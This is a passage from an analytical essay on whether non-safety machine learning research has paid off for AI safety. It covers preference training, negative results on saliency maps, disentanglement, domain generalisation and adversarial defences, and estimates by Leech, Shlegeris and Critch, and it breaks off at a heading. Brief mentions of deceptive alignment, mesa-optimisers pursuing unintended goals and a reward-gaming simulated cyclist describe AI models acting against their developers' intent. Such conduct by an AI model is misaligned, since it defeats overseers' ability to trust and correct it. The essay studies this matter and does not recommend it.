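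Inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour is hard because many rewards explain the same actions. A reward of zero for everything makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with anything the agent does. Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring rewards under which the observed actions were clearly better than the alternatives. Their method worked on small problems such as a five-by-five grid. Inferring rewards is harder with people because they make mistakes. Someone who walks home the long way may enjoy the park, dislike the main road or have misread the map. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that observing behaviour and preferring simple explanations is not enough to separate what people want from how they err.

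In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watched a program play a game such as Tetris and signalled approval or disapproval as it went. The program learned to predict these signals and chose the moves with the highest predicted approval. It learned simple games quickly, but someone had to watch constantly, which seemed impractical for tasks that take millions of steps to learn.

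In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind found a way to use much less of people's time. They showed a person two short clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned scores that would account for the answers, on the assumption that

probability that the person prefers A to B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is the total score of a clip. If A scores one point more than B, the person should prefer it about 73% of the time. The program then trained against the reward model and needed a person's judgement on less than 1% of what it did. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which nobody had written a reward function.

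This research was directed at giving AI systems goals that are hard to write down. It drew on several earlier lines of work. Christiano and colleagues cited both inverse reinforcement learning and TAMER, but they wrote that their algorithm followed the basic approach of Riad Akrour and colleagues, who had published on learning from preferences in 2012 and 2014. Preference training is therefore a late success of inverse reinforcement learning only in a loose sense. Inverse reinforcement learning contributed more directly to AI safety through a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, which used it to describe a robot that must learn what its owner wants.

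### Whether preference training was a safety payoff

Preference training (reinforcement learning from human feedback) reached the third grade when OpenAI used it on InstructGPT and then ChatGPT in 2022. People disagree about whether it did more to improve safety or, as Ngo believes, to speed up AI development. In *What just happened?*, he recalls that a researcher who had been on the team described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web", because WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the preference training. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that ChatGPT's effect equalled about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of its success to preference training.

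In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defends the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, but does not regard research on the method as automatically beneficial. He argues that the work mattered little commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also thinks that holding it back would have created an "overhang", in which people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed.

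Ngo rejects both arguments. Against the first, he cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. Ngo believes the larger model had also learned from example answers, but OpenAI's summary compares InstructGPT with GPT-3 itself. Because InstructGPT had learned from both example answers and preferences, that comparison cannot show how much the preferences added. Ngo also cites an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which lacked preference training and produced unhinged replies. But if preference training prevents such replies, it makes chatbots better behaved as well as easier to sell.

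Ngo's answer to the overhang argument is stronger. Work done earlier normally leaves time for more work later, so anyone who claims that faster progress now means slower progress later must say what will slow it. He describes safety researchers using the same argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, which left almost nothing that could slow progress later.

Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* doubts that the safety researchers made much difference, arguing that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built the same thing or something equally good without them. This may well be right, but it reduces the researchers' credit as much as their blame. A defender who says that others would have made chatbots commercially successful anyway cannot also count the resulting improvement in the chatbots' behaviour as a benefit of safety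 research.

The safety benefit of preference training is limited. Ten years ago, researchers worried about how anyone could write human values into a program. Developers now routinely train models on human judgements instead, which is progress on an important problem. But Barez and colleagues warn that this training is not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing different goals.

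Even Ngo is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, so it is fairest to classify preference training as a payoff of the third grade with an unknown net effect.

### Verdicts in 2018, 2022 and 2026

The table below scores each idea under two rules. Under the strict rule, an idea gets credit only if safety researchers use something close to the original method for its original purpose. Under the lenient rule, it gets credit for any later version documented as derived from the original. Verdicts are based only on what was public by the end of the year, and a citation alone earns no credit.

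Some entries are debatable. Under the strict rule, influence functions do not count as having paid off in 2026, because the version Grosse and colleagues used estimates a different quantity from the one Koh and Liang had in mind. Under the lenient rule, sparse coding counts as having paid off in 2022 only because a group of safety researchers posted early experiments with sparse autoencoders that December. Inverse reinforcement learning gets the third grade only if preference training, which is loosely connected to it, counts as its descendant.

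The verdicts depend more on the choice of rule than on the eight years between the first and last. None of the four ideas gains a payoff after 2018 under the strict rule, but all four do better in 2026 than in 2018 under the lenient one.

| Idea | Rule on salvage | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (2017) | Strict | Too early to judge | No payoff | No payoff |
| | Lenient | Too early to judge | No payoff | Used in safety experiments |
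| Sparse coding (1996) | Strict | No payoff | No payoff | No payoff |
| | Lenient | No payoff | Used in safety experiments | Used on a deployed model |
| Inverse reinforcement learning (2000) | Strict | Used in a safety method | Used in a safety method | Used in a safety method |
| | Lenient | Used in a safety method | Used on a deployed model | Used on a deployed model |
| TAMER (2009) | Strict | No payoff | No payoff | No payoff |
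| | Lenient | Used in a safety method | Used on a deployed model | Used on a deployed model |

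## Negative results and what they changed in safety work

The ideas in those three histories paid off because somebody found a new use for them. Research can also help by failing, if the failure stops safety researchers from relying on a method that does not work. Four bodies of machine learning research show how hard it is to prove that this has happened. Researchers hoped each would make models easier to understand or more reliable, but between 2018 and 2020 a well-known study of each showed that the methods did much less than people had thought.

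### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a neural network's decision. If a network labels a photograph "bird", the map should highlight the bird. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). Other methods alter the gradient to get a cleaner map. For example, guided backpropagation discards negative values while working back through the network.

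People often judged these methods by how sensible their maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead tested whether the maps depended on anything the network had learned. They replaced the weights of a network trained on ImageNet photographs with random numbers in 17 stages, working back from the output until all the weights were random, and redrew the maps after each stage. A map that explains the network's decisions should change drastically, because a randomised network no longer recognises anything.

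| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changed |
| GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer | Map changed |
| Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM | No change |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient multiplied by input | Map looked similar, but its pattern of positive and negative values was lost |

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. A network trained this way can memorise more than 95% of its training labels, but it does no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still produced plausible maps for these networks. They give the example of medical scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation of a scan stays the same after the shuffle, it cannot have explained how the scan relates to the right diagnosis.

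Methods that multiply the gradient by the image produce misleading pictures because the product is zero wherever a pixel is zero, whatever the network does. A handwritten digit on a black background will therefore show up in the map even if the gradient is random. The output of guided backpropagation closely resembles that of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model. Anyone who sees the outline of a bird in the map may wrongly conclude that the network relied on the bird.

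The verdict on guided backpropagation is open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the weight test's result depends on the images used. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. Adebayo and colleagues had presented their tests as a step towards better evaluation rather than a verdict on existing methods.

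Some evidence suggests that doubts about saliency maps affected the direction of safety research. In 2020 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, began using the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report that Olah has confirmed more than once that he coined it to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which faced growing scepticism. However, only one of the seven papers they cite as examples of that scepticism is by Adebayo and colleagues. Olah had also been comparing neural networks to computer programs since 2015, so he might have pursued the same research under another name even if nobody had tested saliency maps by randomising a network's weights.

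The influence of the test is easier to trace. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied it to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, citing Adebayo and colleagues as their precedent. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. To score an autoencoder, researchers commonly have a language model describe each feature, then check how well the description predicts where the feature activates. In many settings the scores for trained and random models were similar, especially for the larger models. But the features differed, as those in the random models tended to respond to single words or word fragments, and they did not become more abstract in later layers.

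Heap and colleagues recommended that researchers routinely include randomised models for comparison. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) proposed a related check that fixes parts of the autoencoder at random values. Computer vision researchers still use the original test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier.

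Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, list the saliency result among their reasons for putting fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability as a whole. If they are right, the researchers who left saliency maps for mechanistic interpretability moved from one unproductive programme to another. Evidence that a negative result changed a research plan therefore does not show that the plan improved.

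Saliency maps are still used despite the negative findings. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) counts them among the methods that dominate real-world practice. Safety researchers are more dismissive. Dan Hendrycks and others, in a survey of research areas for the Effective Altruism Forum, describe nearly all work on saliency maps as "known to be bad" and recommend more work on the limits of explanation methods. Barez and colleagues distinguish methods for identifying which inputs mattered from mechanistic interpretability, but say the former can assist the latter.

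### Disentangled representations

A network that compresses images describes each one with a short list of numbers. In a disentangled representation, each number corresponds to one property of the scene, so one might record a car's size and another its brightness. Such a description would be much easier for people to inspect than an ordinary one. During the 2010s, many researchers hoped that networks could learn disentangled representations from unlabelled images.

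In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about the models and the data. Let z be a list of two or more independent properties. Their theorem states that infinitely many reversible transformations f exist for which

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
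- every number in f(z) depends on every number in z.

Two properties are enough to see why this matters. Suppose that size z₁ and brightness z₂ vary independently and that each follows a standard bell curve. Now define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These mixtures, u and v, are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. A model that describes cars by u and v can therefore produce the same images, in the same proportions, as one that uses size and brightness. But changing u alone changes both size and brightness. You can't tell from unlabelled images alone which description is disentangled.

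The theorem covers arbitrary data, so existing methods might still have worked on real images if their built-in assumptions suited those images. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, running each of six leading methods at six strengths, from 50 random starting points, on seven datasets. They graded the models with six published measures of disentanglement.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%. The random starting point accounted for the remaining 41%, about as much as the method alone.

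A researcher could live with so much luck if there were a way to recognise the good models. But the measures of disentanglement require labels, which the methods were meant to do without. Scores that need no labels, such as how accurately a model reconstructs its images, showed no clear relationship to disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also tried settings that had scored well elsewhere and compared them with a random choice:

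| Where the settings had scored well | How often they did at least as well as a random choice |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, same measure | 80.7% |
| Same dataset, different measure | 62.6% |
| Different dataset, same measure | 59.3% |
| Different dataset, different measure | 54.9% |

Even a disentangled representation might not have been worth the effort. Supporters had argued that disentanglement would let later programs learn from fewer examples, but models with higher scores did not reliably have this advantage. Locatello and colleagues warned against reading too much into this, since few of their models were well disentangled and they had not tested other possible benefits, such as interpretability. In a longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they add that measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

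Safety researchers now face a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which also learn without labels. The theorem does not rule these out, because sparsity is the kind of extra assumption it shows is needed. The experiments are more worrying, because they showed that accurate reconstruction is a poor sign that a model has found the right parts. Six years later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent months judging its autoencoders by how well they reconstructed their inputs. Korznikov and colleagues have since tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variation in the data.

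The earlier study could have saved safety researchers some of that time. It may not have seemed relevant, since it dealt with small images and a different kind of network. Safety researchers apparently had to learn the lesson again. Anyone who wants to count the study as a benefit to safety work would have to name a team that changed its plans because of it.

### Generalisation to new data sources

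Models often fail when the data they are used on differ from their training data. For example, a system trained on scans from one hospital may do badly on scans from another. Researchers in domain generalisation try to prevent this by training on several sources and looking for patterns that hold in all of them. In a typical test, they train a classifier on photographs, cartoons and paintings, then measure how well it recognises sketches.

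By 2020 researchers had published dozens of special methods for training models to work on data from new sources, but they had tested them on different datasets and chosen the settings in different ways. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared eight of these methods with ordinary training, which pools all the sources and minimises the average error. They used seven image datasets, held out one source at a time for testing and gave every method 20 attempts at finding good settings. They repeated the entire study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

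The results depended partly on how the settings were chosen. A fair choice can use only the training sources, either by setting aside some images from each or by holding out one whole source at a time. A third option uses images from the test source, which would be cheating in practice but shows what a method might achieve with ideal settings.

| How the settings were chosen | Ordinary training | Best special method | Worst special method |
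|---|---|---|---|
| Images set aside from each training source | 67.0% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| One training source held out at a time | 63.8% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| Images from the test source | 68.9% | 69.4% | 68.2% |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests, no special method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one percentage point. Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published results on four standard datasets. They thought this was probably due to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. They did not claim to have refuted the earlier papers, because some of the special methods might have improved with the same changes.

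The averages can hide results on individual datasets, such as Colored MNIST, where the colour of a handwritten digit is a clue to its label but the clue changes from one source to another. When settings were chosen on the test source, a method called invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. When they were chosen on images set aside from the training sources, the two methods reached 51.8% and 52.0%. Invariant risk minimisation could ignore the misleading clue only when tuned on data from the test source, which its users would not have.

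Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released their software so that others could add new methods. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that special methods did badly because they sacrificed ordinary accuracy to find patterns shared by all the sources. It proposes looking for such patterns only among solutions that already do as well as possible on the training data. The negative result still seemed to need explaining three years later, and researchers treated it as a reason to design better methods rather than give up.

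The effect on safety work is much less clear. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a roadmap for safety research, recommends testing models on "wild" changes in the data that cause large drops in accuracy, rather than mild ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already questioned whether the usual datasets were realistic enough. But the same advice could have come from experience with self-driving cars, which the roadmap discusses at length, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence.

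The problem remains important for safety. Google DeepMind's linear probe succeeded on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which fits Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's earlier finding that a simple method, properly set up, matches or beats one designed to generalise. The DeepMind team discovered this through its own comparison.

### Defences against adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model go wrong. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake one animal for another. An attacker usually finds such a change by following the gradient, adjusting the pixels step by step in the direction that most increases the model's error. From about 2014, researchers proposed many ways to defend classifiers.

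*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted by a leading machine learning conference that year. All nine were supposed to hold even against an attacker with full access to the model, though none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the model's underlying weakness. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

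One of the defences, thermometer encoding, converts the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. Because this slight change has no effect on the row, the gradient is zero and gives an attacker no guidance. Athalye and colleagues overcame this by running the model as usual but calculating the gradient as if the encoding changed smoothly with brightness. The resulting directions were slightly wrong but good enough to find adversarial examples.

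Other defences added randomness, so that the gradient pointed in a different direction each time it was computed. The attackers overcame this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. The inventors of one such defence had dismissed a stronger attack of this kind as computationally impossible.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
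| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding of the image | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

The rows are not comparable because the datasets differ, but the fall within each row is large. Adversarial training, in which the model is trained on adversarial examples, held up much better. With this defence alone, the model kept 47% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 256 brightness levels. Adding thermometer encoding reduced the protection.

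Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs that a defence is only hiding the gradient. One is that an attacker with full access to the model does worse than one without it. Another is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change. They advised researchers to state exactly which attackers a defence should stop, and to test it with attacks designed specifically to defeat it.

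Other researchers did adopt the warning signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report that researchers commonly treated the five signs as a sufficient test, and show that the list misses some defences that hide the gradient. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case, so researchers who treated it as conclusive repeated the mistake it was meant to prevent.

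It is harder to show that the result changed a decision in AI safety. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both the 2018 study and the 2021 safety roadmap, which states that defences were struggling to keep up with attacks and urges researchers to look beyond tiny changes to images. His experience of breaking defences probably influenced that advice. However, Carlini and Wagner had already broken ten methods of detecting adversarial examples in 2017, and Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that others had already made many of their recommendations. The roadmap might have contained the same advice without the 2018 study.

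In a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks describes progress on adversarial robustness as slow and notes that no model matched human robustness even on handwritten digits. The contest between attackers and defenders has since extended to language models.

### Whether any research can fail

All four studies taught researchers something. If that counts as a payoff, all four lines of research succeeded, and it is hard to imagine one that would fail. Even a project that produces no result could warn others that the problem is hard. Raymond Isenson ran into this difficulty when he decided that Project Hindsight could not define failure.

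A possible reply is to count a negative result as a safety payoff only if it meets two conditions:

- **A changed decision.** Someone can name a safety decision that the result changed, such as a new test or an abandoned plan.
- **No cheaper route.** Directed safety research would not have found the same thing as cheaply.

The first condition, that a safety researcher has acted on the negative result by the scoring date, follows from the value of information. A negative result that doesn't meet this condition counts as a miss, however interesting it is, so research can still be judged to have failed.

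Credit for a useful negative result should also go to the research that produced it, not to the method it criticises. Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test may have been useful to safety researchers, but that does not make saliency maps a success. A warning about guided backpropagation, for example, only returns researchers to where they would have been if nobody had invented the method. The critics can claim a net benefit when their lesson applies to something else, as it did when Heap and colleagues used the test on sparse autoencoders, and the credit for that belongs to the people who devised the test.

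The condition about cost is strict because a safety team can often learn what it needs from a small experiment. The team usually needs to know whether the one method it plans to use is better than a simple alternative, rather than whether a whole field works. Google DeepMind found that a linear probe was the better detector without training 45,900 networks. Locatello and colleagues estimated that repeating their experiments would take 2.52 years on a single graphics processor of the time. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, that is about $22,000, much less than a researcher's annual salary. Their theorem needs no computing, and mathematicians had proved a similar result in 1999.

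But teams can spend months on a method before anyone thinks to run a quick test of it. A fair comparison has to include that lost time as well as the effort of running the test. This is the best argument for giving credit to negative results from outside the field, because a published warning can prompt a team to run the test on the first day. The value of the warning depends on how soon the team would have thought of the test anyway. Teams would probably have thought of testing on randomised networks quite soon. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how researchers studying language models discovered in 2018 and 2019 that some of their methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. A team led by Trenton Bricken compared trained and random models in its work on sparse autoencoders in 2023, two years before Heap and colleagues did.

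The table shows whether each of the four studies meets each condition. "Not established" means the link to a safety decision is unproven, though such a decision may exist.

| Study | Safety decision that changed | Could directed work have found it as cheaply? | Safety payoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, saliency maps | Heap and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on randomised models | Probably, since others were using similar comparisons | Meets the first condition, probably not the second |
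| Locatello and colleagues, disentangled representations | Not established | Probably, at modest cost | Not on this evidence |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, new data sources | Not established | Yes for a single method, less clearly for the whole field | Not on this evidence |
| Athalye and colleagues, adversarial examples | Not established, though robustness researchers adopted the warning signs | Possibly, by a team with the same skill at attacking models | Possible, if robustness research counts as safety work |

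The number of hits among the four studies depends heavily on the rule for counting them. If any useful lesson counts, all four are hits. If someone must be able to name a safety decision that the study changed, one clearly qualifies. If it must also be true that directed work could not have found the answer with as few resources, there may be none. These are among the best-known negative results in machine learning, so an ordinary one would probably do worse under every rule.

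The condition about cost is too strict for a hit rate, because positive results do not have to meet it. Sparse coding gets credit for its use in Anthropic's audits even though safety researchers might have invented something similar themselves. Applying the condition only to negative results would unfairly make them look worse. The condition belongs in funding decisions, where the money could go to directed work instead. For a hit rate, a negative result should count if someone can name the decision it changed.

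The best-documented benefit in the four cases counts as a payoff without a special rule for negative results. Heap and colleagues adopted a testing procedure and ran it in an interpretability experiment, which already meets the second grade of payoff. The warning signs would qualify in the same way if a safety team used them to evaluate a defence. A separate rule is needed only when the benefit is that researchers decided not to do something.

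Those cases are also the most likely to go unrecorded. A researcher who drops an idea right after reading about the impossibility theorem will probably never mention the decision in print. The changed-decision test therefore underestimates the value of negative results, and nobody knows by how much. Funders could learn more by asking grant holders at the end of each project which published results led them to change or abandon a plan.

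## Estimates and forecasts by AI safety researchers

Many uses of outside research are never mentioned in publications, so some safety researchers have tried to estimate its value from what they know of the field. Their figures are guesses, but several date from 2020, so some can now be compared with later events.

### Leech's model of the academic contribution

In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. Estimates like this helped convince Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, that AI safety was the best thing to work on. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Leech argues that these estimates were too low because they left out academics who work on related problems for other reasons. For example, someone who stops a classifier from failing on noisy images in order to make it more useful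 may also be helping with safety.

Leech compares two groups. The first, the dedicated community, works explicitly on the control of very advanced AI, whether independently, on the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI, or at non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Perhaps a third of this work took place at universities, and Leech counted it only under the dedicated community. The second group is academic computer scientists who work on AI, whose number Leech estimated at 84,000 to 103,000.

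Most of those academics do nothing relevant to safety, so the next step is to estimate the relevant share of their work, SR:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- **C** is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable.
- **S** is the share that aims at short-term safety, meaning the safety of present systems.
- **CS** is the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety.
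- **SL** is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term safety, meaning the control of future systems with general intelligence.

The size of the field multiplied by SR gives the amount of relevant work, measured in researchers. Leech then assumed that this work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, so five adjacent researchers count as one dedicated researcher.

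Leech entered guesses for the four shares in an online spreadsheet and warned readers not to trust the average results. Some invented values show how the formula behaves. Suppose that 90% of research is on capabilities, 2% is on short-term safety, and 5% of the capabilities work also helps with short-term safety. The result then depends on SL:

| SL | Relevant share, SR | Relevant academics | After the 80% discount |
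|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.065% | 55 to 67 | 11 to 13 |
| 10% | 0.65% | 546 to 670 | 109 to 134 |
| 50% | 3.25% | 2,730 to 3,348 | 546 to 670 |

SL multiplies both terms, so the total is proportional to it. Leech concedes that if short-term and long-term safety are separate problems, the relevance of academic work could be close to zero.

The conclusion that academics contribute about as much as the dedicated community holds even if only a small share of academic AI research is relevant to safety. Leech counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, since late 2018. Academic AI is such a large field that academics would match them, even after the discount, if about 0.5% of its research were relevant. The model is also conservative in some respects, since it omits other academic subjects and industry, which published about a tenth as many AI papers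 as academia.

However, the model measures effort instead of results. SR is the share of research on relevant topics, whether or not safety researchers ever used it. The hit rate could be much lower than SR, because most work on a relevant topic may go unused. It could also be higher, because useful ideas sometimes come from topics that nobody would have called relevant, as sparse coding came from the study of vision.

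### A list without a denominator

To check the model, Leech looked for academic work that had mattered to alignment and found nine examples from about two decades. They include adversarial training, as well as inverse reinforcement learning and TAMER, whose later histories are complicated. More theoretical examples include AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent; the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement; and empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings.

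Leech called this a cursory check and said the nine were just notable things he had happened across. He reasoned that if someone with a shallow knowledge of AI could think of nine, there were probably many more. That is a fair argument about the number of successes, but his list, like any made from memory, leaves out the attempts that failed.

A second list would at least improve the count of successes. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. The same calculation works for two lists that people draw up independently:

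estimated total = (length of list 1 × length of list 2) ÷ number of items on both

If someone else listed 12 academic contributions and three of them were also among the nine on Leech's list, the estimated total would be 9 × 12 ÷ 3 = 36. That would probably be too low, since both people would tend to remember the same famous work. Calculating a rate would still require a denominator.

Leech also looked at the dedicated community's work. An annual review by a writer known as Larks covered about 50 paper-sized pieces of it from 2019. Leech thought two of them were more significant than anything on the academic list. One described advanced AI as a collection of specialised services instead of a single agent. The other analysed mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves pursue goals, possibly different from the ones their developers intended.

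### Shlegeris's reply

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher now at the non-profit Redwood Research, objected that this comparison undermined Leech's conclusion, because academia had produced nine relevant things in two decades while the dedicated community had produced two better ones in a year. He gave roughly a 30% chance that Leech was about right on the relative contributions. But he thought it more likely that the dedicated community did something like 70% of the work, weighted by value, which would mean the discount on adjacent work should be much larger than 80%.

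The 70% implies a ratio of effectiveness per person. If D people in the dedicated community produce 70% of the value and A academics produce the other 30%, then

value per dedicated researcher ÷ value per academic = (0.7 ÷ D) ÷ (0.3 ÷ A)

Shlegeris did not give headcounts. Leech's figures for the dedicated community vary more than tenfold, so the ratio does too. The table uses 84,000 to 103,000 for A.

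| Who counts as the dedicated community | D | Value per person, relative to an academic working on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time researchers who had posted on the Alignment Forum | 37 | 5,300 to 6,500 times |
| Everyone who had posted there since late 2018 | 94 | 2,100 to 2,600 times |
| Researchers in the review of 2019 | about 110 | 1,800 to 2,200 times |
| Members of an AI safety mailing group, nearly all junior | 400 | 490 to 600 times |

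An estimate based on conference papers is similar to the one in the bottom row. Silva and Oduro classified 0.5% of the 2020 conference papers they reviewed as safety research. If those papers produced 70% of the total value, the average safety paper was worth about 460 times as much as the average non-safety paper.

These ratios sound extreme because they compare safety researchers with everyone else in AI, including people who design better advertising systems. Leech's 80% discount applies only to relevant academic work, and implies that dedicated work is five times as effective. With the invented SR of 0.65% and 94 dedicated researchers, Shlegeris's 70% implies that dedicated work is 14 to 17 times as effective as relevant academic work, a discount of 93% to 94%. Excluding irrelevant research, Leech and Shlegeris therefore disagree by a factor of about three.

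They disagree about what kind of problem alignment is. Shlegeris believes it requires focused attention, so people trying to do something else will rarely help with its core problems. Someone who thinks this will also assign a low value to most academic work, so the 70% figure is as much a result of Shlegeris's view as evidence for it. Leech liked the idea of weighting contributions by value and asked whether anyone knew of a review that had done so, since headcounts were only a convenient substitute.

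Another commenter, Vojta, gave an even wider range for how much usefulness research loses when researchers don't know about the risks it might address. He thought the loss might be only 10% but would not have been too surprised by 98%, so the remaining usefulness could differ by a factor of 45. A third commenter, who was deploying AI models in hospital radiology departments, believed that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions had no relevance to existential safety because it did not show how models worked. This is one of the few estimates in the discussion that resembles a hit rate, and it implies a rate below 10% for a field that many people expected to help.

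### Searching old papers for missed results

Some people interested in safety have proposed searching past machine learning papers for results that bear on safety although nobody intended them to. A systematic search would produce a better list of these results than anyone could make from memory. In 1998, for example, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with a reward for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in circles near its starting point, a clear early case of specification gaming.

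The most practical method is to have a language model screen the papers and explain their possible connection to safety, then have safety researchers rate its choices. There are far too many papers for experts to read, and if volunteers sent in suggestions, someone would have to sort the good ones from the bad. There is some precedent in materials science, where a team led by Vahe Tshitoyan showed in 2019 that a language model trained only on the abstracts of old papers could predict later discoveries.

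A search like this would start from a known set of papers, so it would have the denominator that Leech lacked. But the papers it found would only be candidates, because a language model can suggest a safety angle for almost any paper, just as researchers can nearly always think of an impact story for work they want to do. To check them, the searchers could mix the model's choices with papers drawn at random, hide which were which, and see which ones safety researchers went on to use. A test of foresight would also need a model trained before the later uses appeared, because a current model's training data already covers many of them.

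The search would also change the hit rate it measured. If a safety team adopts a forgotten method because the search found it, the payoff is real but might never have happened otherwise. The hit rate therefore depends partly on how hard people look, and cheap language models make looking much easier than it was in 2020.

### Critch's scores for research areas

Leech estimated the contribution of academic AI research as a whole. A few months later, Andrew Critch scored ten areas separately in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). Critch uses "existential safety" to mean preventing AI from posing risks as serious as human extinction. He calls the scores entirely subjective and says he made them with essentially no deference to other researchers.

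| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Agent foundations | 3/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
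| Fairness | 6/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Computational social choice | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Out-of-distribution robustness is a system's ability to cope with conditions that differ from those it was trained in. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of agents and their decisions. Computational social choice uses algorithms to turn many people's preferences into a group decision.

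Critch based his helpfulness scores on what services further research would make possible and whether those services would reduce existential risk, given that companies would use them for their own purposes. The scores are not probabilities that safety researchers will use the work. An area could score low because nobody would use it or because its use would do harm. He gave preference learning 1/10 for the second reason. He thought its most likely use was to model consumers well enough to build products they wanted and advertisements they would click on, which would bring powerful AI into use sooner.

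He gave high scores to areas that could help governments. A company can easily resist a rule by claiming that nobody knows how to comply with it, and researchers weaken that excuse if they have already developed a way to comply. This is why fairness and accountability, neither of which was mainly concerned with extinction, scored far higher than preference learning.

### Christiano's disagreement

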